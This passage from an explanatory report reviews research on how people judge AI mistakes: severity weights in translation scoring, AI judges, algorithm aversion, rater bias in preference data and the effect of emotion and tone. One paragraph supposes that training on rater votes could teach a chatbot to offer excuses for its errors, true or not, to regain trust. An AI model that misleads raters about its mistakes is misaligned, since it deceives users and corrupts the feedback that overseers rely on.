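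People may be stricter with AI partly because of the kind of mistakes they expect it to make. Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, showed people graphs of the errors made by two surgeons, one human and one robotic, and asked which graph belonged to which surgeon. One graph showed more errors, most of them minor. The other showed fewer errors, with severe ones about as common as minor ones. Most people assigned the second graph to the robot, and most made the same choice for a driverless car. Someone who expects this pattern may take even a trivial mistake by a chatbot as a sign that it could make a severe one, which might also contribute to the loss of trust after an AI error.

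In another of their experiments, people imagined going to an emergency room with stomach pain. They preferred a human to an AI system for removing their appendix, where severe errors were possible, but had no preference between them for an abdominal X-ray, where only minor errors were possible. Surgery differs from an X-ray in other ways, so the possibility of severe errors may not fully explain their preferences.

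### Who gets the blame

Physicians judge another physician's mistake less harshly than lay people do. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a study of 1,202 American lay people, 1,358 German lay people and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system, which recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

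German physicians rated the decisions 0.67 points higher on average than American lay people did. German lay people rated them slightly lower than the Americans, so nationality probably doesn't explain the physicians' leniency. All three groups blamed the doctor more for rejecting the AI system's advice when it recommended the standard dose:

| Group | Followed the advice | Rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
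| American lay people | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German lay people | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the system recommended a non-standard dose, following it rather than rejecting it made no meaningful difference in any group. The physicians came from four academic hospitals and judged a single case. They also imagined being expert witnesses, while lay people imagined being jurors, and the role itself might encourage leniency.

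Physicians may be less lenient towards a chatbot than towards a colleague. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), an American survey, found that 66% of the public and 57% of physicians held the physician responsible for an error in care delivered with AI, while 33% of the public and 44% of physicians held the company selling the system responsible. Physicians may see more reasons to excuse a colleague. But sympathy for a colleague under pressure has little to do with how they rate a chatbot's answers, because they are judging a company's product.

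### A severity scale for translations

Machine translation researchers have gone further than most in writing down how much each mistake should count. Their most detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), asks raters to highlight every error in a passage and give it a category and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed these weights:

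| Problem | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to pick out separate errors | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Raters mark at most five errors in a passage, so the worst possible score is 25. A translation with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced quotation mark gets 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. A punctuation mistake that changes the meaning, such as dropping the comma from "Let's eat, grandma", is a major error and adds the full 5 points.

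The researchers chose the weights by how consistently they ranked translation systems, not by measuring harm to readers. They fixed the penalty for a minor error at 1, tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major one, and resampled the test passages 10,000 times to see how often each set of weights put the systems in the same order. The chosen weights had the best combined stability across two language pairs, and the ranking they produced also matched the one from a separate group of professional translators. Even so, the exact order of the ten systems recurred in only 39% of the samples for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English.

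The researchers also left out the "critical" level that many MQM schemes place above major, because they thought raters would disagree too much about which errors belonged there. That makes sense for ranking news translations, but on a medical leaflet, a mistranslation that doubled a child's dose would count for 5 points, the same as a serious grammatical error.

Freitag and colleagues compared their results with those of WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. For Chinese to English, WMT had relied on crowd workers who scored each passage from 0 to 100. Professional translators using MQM ranked the systems very differently. They clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, and placed some of the crowd's low-ranked machine systems much higher. The crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the professionals', and some automatic metrics matched the professionals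 more closely.

Expertise only partly explains the large gap that professional translators found between human and machine translations when they listed the errors. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context*, other professional translators who gave each passage a single score didn't find that gap. Hiring professionals to give single scores cost about as much as hiring crowd workers, while having them list errors using MQM cost three times as much. A developer who pays for experts but asks only which answer is better may therefore miss some of what the experts know.

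These comparisons mix noticing with weighing. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, give a better idea of each. They had 13 professional linguists mark errors in English-to-Russian translations. They also used in-house evaluators who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but didn't need translation qualifications, and compared both groups with WMT's own annotators. These are the averages for each passage, with median times:

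| Annotators | Time | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 34 seconds | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 1.74 | 2.59 |

The linguists and the in-house evaluators marked almost the same number of major errors, and most of the additional errors the linguists marked were minor. Careful bilingual readers may therefore catch most serious translation errors without professional training, though the averages don't show whether both groups marked the same ones. The two groups may also have had different thresholds for a major error, because the linguists rated severity on a five-point scale that the researchers later converted to major and minor.

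Which translation came first depended on how the researchers combined the linguists' judgments. When they added up weighted errors, the human translation came third, behind the systems Dubformer and Claude 3.5. When they averaged the linguists' overall scores for accuracy and fluency, the human translation came first by 0.07 points out of 100.

MQM and a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA) are still the de facto standards for WMT, according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026). With ESA, raters highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, then give the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. The highlighted errors guide that score, but each rater decides how much they count. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that WMT's 2025 evaluation used ESA for 14 language pairs. The paper's own professional annotators followed MQM guidelines adapted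 from Freitag and colleagues. Popov and colleagues want five levels of severity, because they think two levels are too coarse for systems whose remaining errors are often subtle.

### Whether AI judges weigh mistakes as people do

Developers who use AI models as judges need them to recognize which errors matter most. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models from several companies choose, from groups of four test questions, the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. It converted these choices into a penalty for each of 15,000 questions using the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer loses 2 points on the median question and about 105 on the most dangerous one.

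These penalties lead to a rule much like the one for chest pain. If the penalty is L for a wrong answer and 2 for needlessly refusing to answer, a model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − 2) / (1 + L). At the median penalty for a wrong answer, this threshold is zero, so the model should always answer. At a penalty of 105, it should answer only when it is at least about 97% sure.

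To check the AI judges, the researchers had 25 master's and PhD students make the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions. The students' and models' rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Individual students often disagreed with one another, and the match improved as the researchers pooled more of their judgments. To test whether the agreement went beyond broad patterns, such as both groups ranking medicine above algebra, the researchers shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source. None of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as 0.71, so the agreement within sources is unlikely to be coincidence, though this test doesn't measure how strong it was.

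The students weren't specialists in most of the subjects, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI judges agree with domain experts. A pharmacist might rank the questions about medicines differently from both the students and the AI judges. The penalties are also set per question, so every wrong answer to a question is penalized equally. For the toddler with a fever, answers of 160 and 1,600 milligrams of paracetamol would carry the same penalty, although the first is barely over the limit and the second could be catastrophic.

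In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct Chinese descriptions of people in photographs and changed one character in each, so that a man became a woman or a boy, or a yellow shirt became a purple shirt or a yellow coat. 25 university students and four AI models scored the altered descriptions from 0 to 100. The judges saw either the photograph or only the correct description, though two of the models could judge only text.

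The students considered the wrong gender the worst error, followed by the wrong color, the wrong age and the wrong type of clothing. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models also rated gender errors the worst, but rated color errors as much less serious than the students did. A fourth model, Doubao, ranked the errors in the same order as the students when judging text alone, but with smaller differences between them. The researchers suggest that people judge color errors harshly because the brain processes color separately from other features, but they didn't test this. People's priorities also vary. In an earlier experiment, crowd workers considered color errors the worst and age errors the mildest.

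When both judged text alone, DeepSeek-V3's scores had the highest correlation with the students', at 0.78. But the students scored color errors about 12 points lower than age errors, while DeepSeek-V3 scored them about 1 point higher. An AI judge can follow people's scores closely overall and still be consistently too lenient about one kind of mistake.

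## Judging a mistake by whether a machine or a person made it

A parent might still trust a nurse who mistakenly recommended 300 milligrams of paracetamol, but stop trusting a chatbot that did the same. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Some researchers also use the term for any preference for human advice, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Losing confidence after a mistake is also different from being angry at the person or machine that made it, and from demanding a lower error rate in advance, as the Swedish public did.

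### Betting on a model or on a person

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted the student's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

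The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups:

- The model group saw 15 of the model's predictions, each followed by the student's true result.
- The human group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the true results.
- The model-and-human group made 15 predictions and saw the model's predictions and the true results alongside their own.
- The control group skipped this stage.

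Everyone then made ten more predictions. Before starting, they had to choose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on all ten, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better bet. On those ten students it missed by 22 percentiles on average, while the participants missed by 27, and choosing it would have earned $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat them. Their confidence in it was also lower, on a scale from 1 to 5:

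| Group | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Saw own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Saw the model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Saw both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point. People who saw their own results lost less confidence in themselves, and that drop could have been due to chance.

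In two further experiments, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about half that of the participants, but people who had seen it perform were again less likely to bet on it. In another experiment, people chose between the model and an earlier participant, so pride in their own judgment can't fully explain the result. Pride may still contribute, because people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's predictions rather than their own.

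Dietvorst and colleagues think people infer more from a machine's mistake than from a person's. A driver who picks a slow route usually dismisses the mistake, but may stop trusting a GPS device that makes the same one. Participants said people were better than a model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That would be a reason to forgive a person, though the questions were exploratory.

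Another explanation is that people want a perfect forecast and think only a human could produce one. The second airline experiment counts against this, because participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right. Among people who believed this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

The same experiment suggests that unrealistic expectations also matter. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. People who had seen the model's results expected 15 from it, and people who had seen their own results expected 8 from themselves. Both estimates fell by about half, so by this measure people learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's. The estimate for the model fell by more states because it started higher.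 The model actually got 6 states exactly right, and people got 2. But confidence fell clearly only for the model, so high expectations probably aren't the whole explanation.

### Taking advice before seeing it fail

People who haven't yet seen an algorithm make a mistake often prefer its advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. They then calculated how far each person had moved toward the advice:

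weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163 and changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who thought it came from other participants gave it 0.30. The gap was similar when people predicted which places songs would take in the charts (0.37 and 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another on a date (0.38 and 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict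 the dating result. On average, the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

The main difference from the earlier experiments is that these participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task but left out the stage where people see results. In their version, 88% bet on the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own prediction. The researchers point out that this is consistent with *Algorithm Aversion*, whose control groups either preferred the model or had no clear preference. The two sets of experiments also measured different things, since an all-or-nothing bet forces people to reject one source, while the weight on advice can capture a small change of mind.

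*Algorithm appreciation* also compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts, about Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over a cyberattack and Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. The lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the lay people did better when it came from an algorithm because they relied on it more.

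These professionals mostly ignored human advice too, so they weren't especially averse to algorithms. They also differed from the lay people in ways besides expertise (for example, 67 of the 70 were men), and three forecasts are too few to show much about accuracy. Some experts do follow advice, such as the physicians who gave up right answers for a model's wrong ones.

A mistake can only damage a rater's confidence in the AI if the rater notices it. A lay rater who misses the overdose has seen nothing go wrong, like the people who took advice about a stranger's weight, whereas a paediatrician who spots it has seen the machine fail, like the participants in the other set of experiments. Experts might therefore seem more hostile to AI than lay people only because they catch more of its errors. This is a guess, since neither set of experiments involved chatbot answers.

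### What the meta-analyses found

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies and found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and didn't think the task needed tailoring to an individual. When either condition failed, they preferred humans. MIT Sloan's summary of the research lists predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as tasks where people tend to prefer AI.

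The preference for AI averaged d = 0.27 and the preference for humans averaged d = −0.50, where d is the difference between the average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for AI is higher than about 61% of the ratings for humans when people prefer AI. When they prefer humans, the average rating for humans is higher than about 69% of the ratings for AI.

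By this account, a rater might welcome a chatbot's help with compound interest but resist its advice on whether a particular child needs a doctor. The rater could welcome or resist its help with the paracetamol question, which is simple arithmetic, something people may think computers excel at, but also concerns a particular child.

Other meta-analyses found smaller average effects. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion of d = −0.21, which varied with the subject and with what the researchers called the AI. They argue that resistance to AI is changing fast and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, which covered 287 results from more than 119,000 people, also found only a small reluctance to accept AI, and that reluctance has been shrinking. An experiment from 2015 may therefore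 overstate how strongly today's raters react, particularly those who use chatbots every day.

It also matters whether people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that separated people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. The summary describes a strong preference for human advice in decisions. Paid raters are bystanders because they judge the answer about dosing a toddler without having to give the dose, so results from people making real decisions may not apply to them. A parent who clicks thumbs-down after using the answer is closer to a decision-maker.

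The most recent review, Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* (2026), also found mixed results. It covers economics experiments from 2020 to 2026. People underused helpful AI in some of them and relied too much on faulty AI in others.

### How one mistake affects trust afterwards

Raters usually judge many answers in a row, so a mistake in one could change how they see the next. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes an experiment at the University of Wisconsin in which 160 students forecast schedules for hospital rooms, with advice from either a computer system or a human specialist. They trusted both equally at first. Halfway through the 14 trials, the students received bad advice, and many of those using the computer then ignored its advice.

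A 2026 paper tested whether an adviser can repair this damage by apologizing. People estimated weights or scored attractiveness with help from an AI system or a human expert, who gave accurate advice and then made a large error. According to OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a software vendor's summary of the paper, the weight people put on advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human when each apologized. Confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human. The 0.11 difference in weight reflects algorithm aversion, but most of the loss would have happened with a human adviser too. These figures come only from the vendor's summary, so they are weaker evidence than the other results here.

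A plain apology from the AI didn't restore trust. In the weight task, blaming something external, such as a lack of similar images in the information the AI had received, worked better than admitting its own limitations. If raters respond the same way when a chatbot apologizes mid-conversation, training on their votes could teach it to make excuses, true or not.

The timing and severity of a mistake also matter. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people review 14 images with an AI classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants, the classifier raised one false alarm, at the beginning, the end or a random point. A comparison group saw no mistakes. An earlier group had rated how severe each false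 alarm was.

At the end, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. Those who saw a severe mistake last gave it 2.72 on average, while those who saw a mild one last gave it 3.35. Overall, trust was only slightly lower when the mistake came last (3.01) than when it came first (3.11), so trust fell mainly when the mistake was both late and severe. In the military task, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe mistake at the end than after no mistake. No such comparison was statistically significant in the social media task.

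Some participants said the classifier's good work after an early mistake had changed their minds. Others wouldn't forgive a serious mistake, whatever else the classifier got right. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The study didn't include a human classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person sooner. When Freel and colleagues left out the participants who saw no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Participants also rated their trust only once, right after the last image, when a late mistake was freshest in their memory. A rater who scores each answer as it comes is also always judging right after the latest output, and could mark an answer down because it follows a severe error.

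### Experts who know the source

In Shekar and colleagues' study of GPT-3's medical answers, physicians rated them higher when they didn't know the source. So few physicians took part that this is only weak evidence of a bias against AI.

Teachers in a much larger experiment were more lenient toward a machine's mistake than toward a colleague's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. The others saw one with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was too generous. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed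 the grade, and asked them what grade the work deserved.

These are the average distances between the teachers' own grades and the fair one:

| Proposed grade | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The teachers corrected a harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences such as subject, experience and county, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance for a colleague's harsh grade. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size in either direction.

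The errors can't have been difficult to detect, because a teacher only had to count the correct answers and multiply by two. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to trust in the AI's competence. But they also report that teachers rated the AI grader's ability below a colleague's in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave those ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying what they had done. The evidence that teachers let harsh AI grades stand more often is stronger than the evidence for why they did so.

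If experts behave like these teachers when developers ask them to correct an AI judge's draft scores, they will leave some unfairly low scores in place. The final scores will then look like expert opinion while partly reflecting the AI judge's errors. Developers can avoid this by asking experts to score each answer before they see the draft score.

In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, investment experts' acceptance of AI advice also depended on what the AI recommended, which a general attitude for or against AI would not predict. The experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but doubted its grasp of tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience and find hard to write down.

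Training can also change how experts respond to a machine's failures. In *Training and AI Aversion*, people trained in a prediction task were slightly more willing to take AI advice than people with equal experience but no training. Their reliance on the AI also fell more after it did badly and rose more after it beat them. If trained raters behave similarly, one bad answer could affect their later scores more than it affects a lay rater's.

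### When a penalty for AI cancels out

The effect of all this on training depends on how developers collect the judgments. The argument below is based on the Bradley-Terry formula, and no one has measured the effect in a training run.

Suppose a rater thinks answer A is worth q_A and answer B is worth q_B, but subtracts a fixed penalty s from anything a machine wrote. In an ordinary preference comparison the model wrote both answers, so the gap between them is

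(q_B − s) − (q_A − s) = q_B − q_A

If a rater marks down every AI answer by the same amount, the penalty cancels out when they compare two answers from the same model. A rater who dislikes AI intensely may therefore cast the same votes as one who loves it. Reward models and DPO both learn from the difference between the two answers, so neither would pick up the dislike. A developer who collects only comparisons of this kind has little reason to worry about a fixed prejudice against AI.

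The penalty cancels out only if the rater applies it equally to both answers. If a rater isn't sure what wrote them and one answer sounds more like a machine, the rater may penalize it more. Telling raters that a model wrote both answers should help, though some might still dislike the one that sounds more like a chatbot.

The penalty remains in absolute scores. If a single rater scores everything, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. But the order can change when raters with different penalties score different answers. Suppose B deserves 4.3 out of 5 and A deserves 4.0. A physician who takes half a point off anything written by AI gives B 3.8, and a lay rater with no such penalty gives A 4.0, so the worse answer scores higher. Having each rater score both answers would fix this. So would subtracting each rater's average from their scores, provided the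 raters saw answers of similar quality.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes have the same weakness, because a user judges one answer at a time and knows a machine wrote it. Marking the answer down for that reason can turn a weak thumbs-up into a thumbs-down. If users who ask medical questions are warier of AI than users who ask for recipes, the model's medical answers will look worse than they are.

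The penalty also remains when raters compare the model's answer with a person's. If the two are equally good and s is 0.5 on the reward scale, the model's answer should win 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38% of the time, instead of half. A reward model fitted to those votes has no direct measure of the raters' prejudice, so it would give lower scores to whatever distinguishes the model's writing from the person's, such as length or frequent lists. Training could then change the model's style without improving its answers. Removing the labels might not prevent this, since raters may recognize a chatbot's answers anyway, as the physicians in Hannover did.

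### When the penalty depends on the mistake

Algorithm aversion, in its strict sense, begins with a mistake, so it doesn't lower the rating of every AI answer by the same amount. Suppose a noticed error lowers the rating of an AI answer by k points more than it would lower the rating of a human one. If A contains a noticed error and B doesn't, B's lead over A is q_B − q_A + k, where q is the rating each answer would get if a person had written it. The k doesn't cancel, even though the model wrote both answers, because it applies only to A.

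Algorithm aversion could improve training by pushing the model to fix visible mistakes faster. Suppose raters notice the overdose in A but would still score A at 2 and B at 1 if people had written both. About 27% of them would choose B. If they take another point off A because a machine made the mistake, the two answers tie and half would choose B. Algorithm aversion wouldn't help correct mistakes that nobody notices.

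However, some of the lost confidence may be in the model as a whole rather than in answer A. A rater who has just seen the overdose might distrust B too. If the rater marks both answers down equally, the comparison between them doesn't change, but a later answer could still score lower than it would have before the severe error. Showing each rater the answers in a different random order would spread this effect evenly across answers, but the effect would still add noise to the scores.

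Suspicion can also make raters more careful. A rater who has caught one wrong dose may start checking the others, and so catch more errors for the rest of the session. Lost trust and extra care would both lower the scores of wrong answers, but only lost trust would lower the scores of correct ones.

The evidence for a fixed penalty among lay raters is weak. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They didn't systematically favor the human answers. That task is closer to rating than most in this field, and labels also had little effect on Shekar and colleagues' lay participants. Physicians may apply a penalty, but the evidence comes from a very small group.

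Antoniou also separates two reasons people avoid algorithms: they believe algorithms are less able, or they dislike them regardless of ability. Dislike is closer to a fixed s. A belief about ability would probably vary by subject and change as the rater sees more answers, so its effect is less likely to cancel when scores from different subjects or sessions are combined.

The evidence that trust falls after a mistake is stronger, but it comes mostly from people deciding whether to rely on a forecast or a classifier. To measure the effect on ratings, researchers could show some raters a dangerous error early in their sessions and others the same error late, attributing it to either a person or a model. They could then compare the scores that the early and late groups give to identical correct answers in between.

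## How emotion and tone change the judgment

A mistake can frighten or anger a rater as well as lower their confidence in the AI. Its emotional salience, meaning how strongly it provokes feeling, may be out of proportion to the harm it does. A chatbot that steers a woman towards nursing when she asks about careers might anger a rater more than one that doubles a toddler's dose of paracetamol. Tone can also sway raters, including those who haven't noticed anything wrong.

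### Dread and expected deaths

The best-known evidence that feelings shape judgments of risk comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues. In the late 1970s they asked a small group of risk professionals and several groups of lay people, including members of the League of Women Voters, to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The researchers also had estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of these. The experts' average ratings followed the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" as another word for yearly deaths. The lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately.

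The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, while the experts ranked it 20th. Yet the League members expected it to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, so mistakes about the number of deaths don't fully explain their ranking. Much of the difference came from dread, which people felt most strongly about hazards that could kill many people at once, or that they hadn't chosen and couldn't control. Unfamiliarity also mattered, especially when a hazard was new, invisible or slow to show its effects.

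Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a similar gap. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked chemical waste and water pollution highest. Radon may have frightened people less partly because it seeps into houses from the ground, with no company to blame.

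Critics object that experts have feelings and values too. Counting deaths is itself a choice about what matters, since it gives a skier who accepted the danger the same weight as a child who lives beside a waste dump. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of 375 lay people with 46 nanotechnology experts. Gaps in knowledge couldn't fully explain their disagreement, and values seemed to matter as well.

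Dread can also reflect things worth caring about, such as whether people consented to a risk or can control it. A parent who follows a chatbot's advice takes a risk on behalf of a toddler who can't agree to it. A rater who penalizes the overdose more than its expected harm justifies isn't necessarily confused, and the same could be true of the Swedish respondents who wanted no missed emergencies. Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason to penalize an answer, since a rater uneasy about AI only because it is new may mark down a harmless one.

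### How AI specialists and the public weigh risk

Brauner and colleagues compared about 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who research AI. These academics are experts on AI, not on the subject of any particular answer, so a paediatrician would have counted as a member of the public.

The survey covered 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each participant saw 15 of them at random and rated how likely, risky and useful each was, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100, then estimated how strongly perceived risk and benefit predicted overall value:

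| | AI specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 19 | 35 |
| Average benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Average overall value | −4 | −20 |
| Weight of risk | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.623 | 0.703 |

Among specialists who see the same benefit in AI, the model predicts that someone who rates its risks 10 points higher will value AI about 2 points less. Among members of the public, the predicted difference is 3.6 points. Benefit had about three times as much weight as risk among specialists, and about twice as much among the public. These weights come from comparing people's average ratings, so they don't show how one person would trade off risk and benefit in a single case.

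People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among specialists. The two needn't go together, since a technology can be both dangerous and useful. In *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, Petrova (2026) attributes the pattern to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that beneficial things are safe and risky things are useless. If that is right, specialists use the shortcut too, which supports the critics' point about experts' feelings.

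Specialists rated self-driving cars as much less risky than the public did (−11 against 36), but they rated an AI that knows everything about a person as riskier (74 against 61). The overall differences between the groups were small, and according to Petrova, the data date from early 2023, just after ChatGPT had set off a wave of news coverage. A US survey, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, also found the public far more concerned than AI experts. Neither survey asked anyone to judge a chatbot's answer.

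### Anger at people and at machines

People seem to get angrier at a person's mistake than at a machine's. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025) ran an experiment with 250 people that varied whether a human or an AI made an error, and whether the error was minor or severe. The human's errors provoked stronger negative emotions at both levels. The gap was smaller among people who credited AI with more "experience", which in research on how people perceive minds generally means the capacity to feel.

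This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because a parent could be furious with a nurse but still trust them, and could stop using a chatbot without feeling much anger. People can therefore judge the nurse's mistake more harshly in an experiment that measures anger, and the chatbot's more harshly in one that measures loss of trust.

Experiments suggest that chatbots attract less anger when they seem more human, although we might expect the opposite if people are angrier at humans. *Anger Against the Algorithm?*, by Bellger, Brendel and colleagues, found in a study of 210 people that errors by generative AI caused less anger and frustration when the AI seemed more human. *Artificial Normality*, by Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, suggests from two experiments that this happens because minor errors look normal coming from something humanlike, so people look less hard for the cause and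 stay more satisfied.

A humanlike manner can also make mistakes more damaging to trust. In Fortune (2026), researchers describe their study in which 50 people talked with the humanoid robot Pepper. Pepper's mistakes made people more suspicious, especially when it was expressive. The mistakes included interrupting people and pushing illogical suggestions, which are harder to overlook than a wrong number in a fluent paragraph.

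*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) found that the kind of mistake an AI made affected trust more clearly than anger. The 162 participants read about a user, Alice, whose chatbot gave biased career advice (suggesting nursing or teaching when she said she liked problem-solving and teamwork), cited an article that didn't exist, or gave the wrong time for a reservation. They rated from 1 to 7 whether each mistake would make them angry and whether they would stop using the chatbot. The two ratings averaged 3.69 for the invented article, 3.43 for the wrong time and 3.27 for the biased advice, differences that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But participants were significantly more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after either of the other mistakes.

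Participants disagreed sharply about the biased advice, though the average does not show it. In written comments, about 40% of them treated it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. One thought Alice was being oversensitive, while another saw blatant sexism. Raters could therefore notice the same bias and still vote in opposite directions. The study used only one story for each kind of mistake, so a different example of bias or invention might have produced different reactions.

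### When a warm tone hides the error

Raters can get angry about a mistake only if they know about it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics, and rated the wrong answers almost as accurate as the right ones (3.62 and 3.77 on average). When they learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.42 points, about three times as much as it rose when they learned that an answer was right.

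A warm tone can influence a rater who never learns of the mistake. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots' medical answers contained a wider range of emotions than doctors' answers, although most of what the chatbots said was neutral. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well out of date, 100 patient questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth site. Two coders labeled each sentence as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions, including compassion, hope and fear.

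Neutral content was the largest category in all but two of the 300 answers, but 13 of the physicians' 100 answers were entirely neutral, compared with one of the chatbots' 200. Both compassion and fear were more prominent in Gemini's answers than in the physicians', so its extra emotion wasn't all comforting. Gemini's answers averaged 889 words and ChatGPT's 477, compared with 194 for the physicians'. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show whether warmth conceals errors.

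Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied both the warmth and the accuracy of a chatbot. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot answered about half of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. Some participants got a neutral version, while others got a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language. Everyone could search the web or consult another AI.

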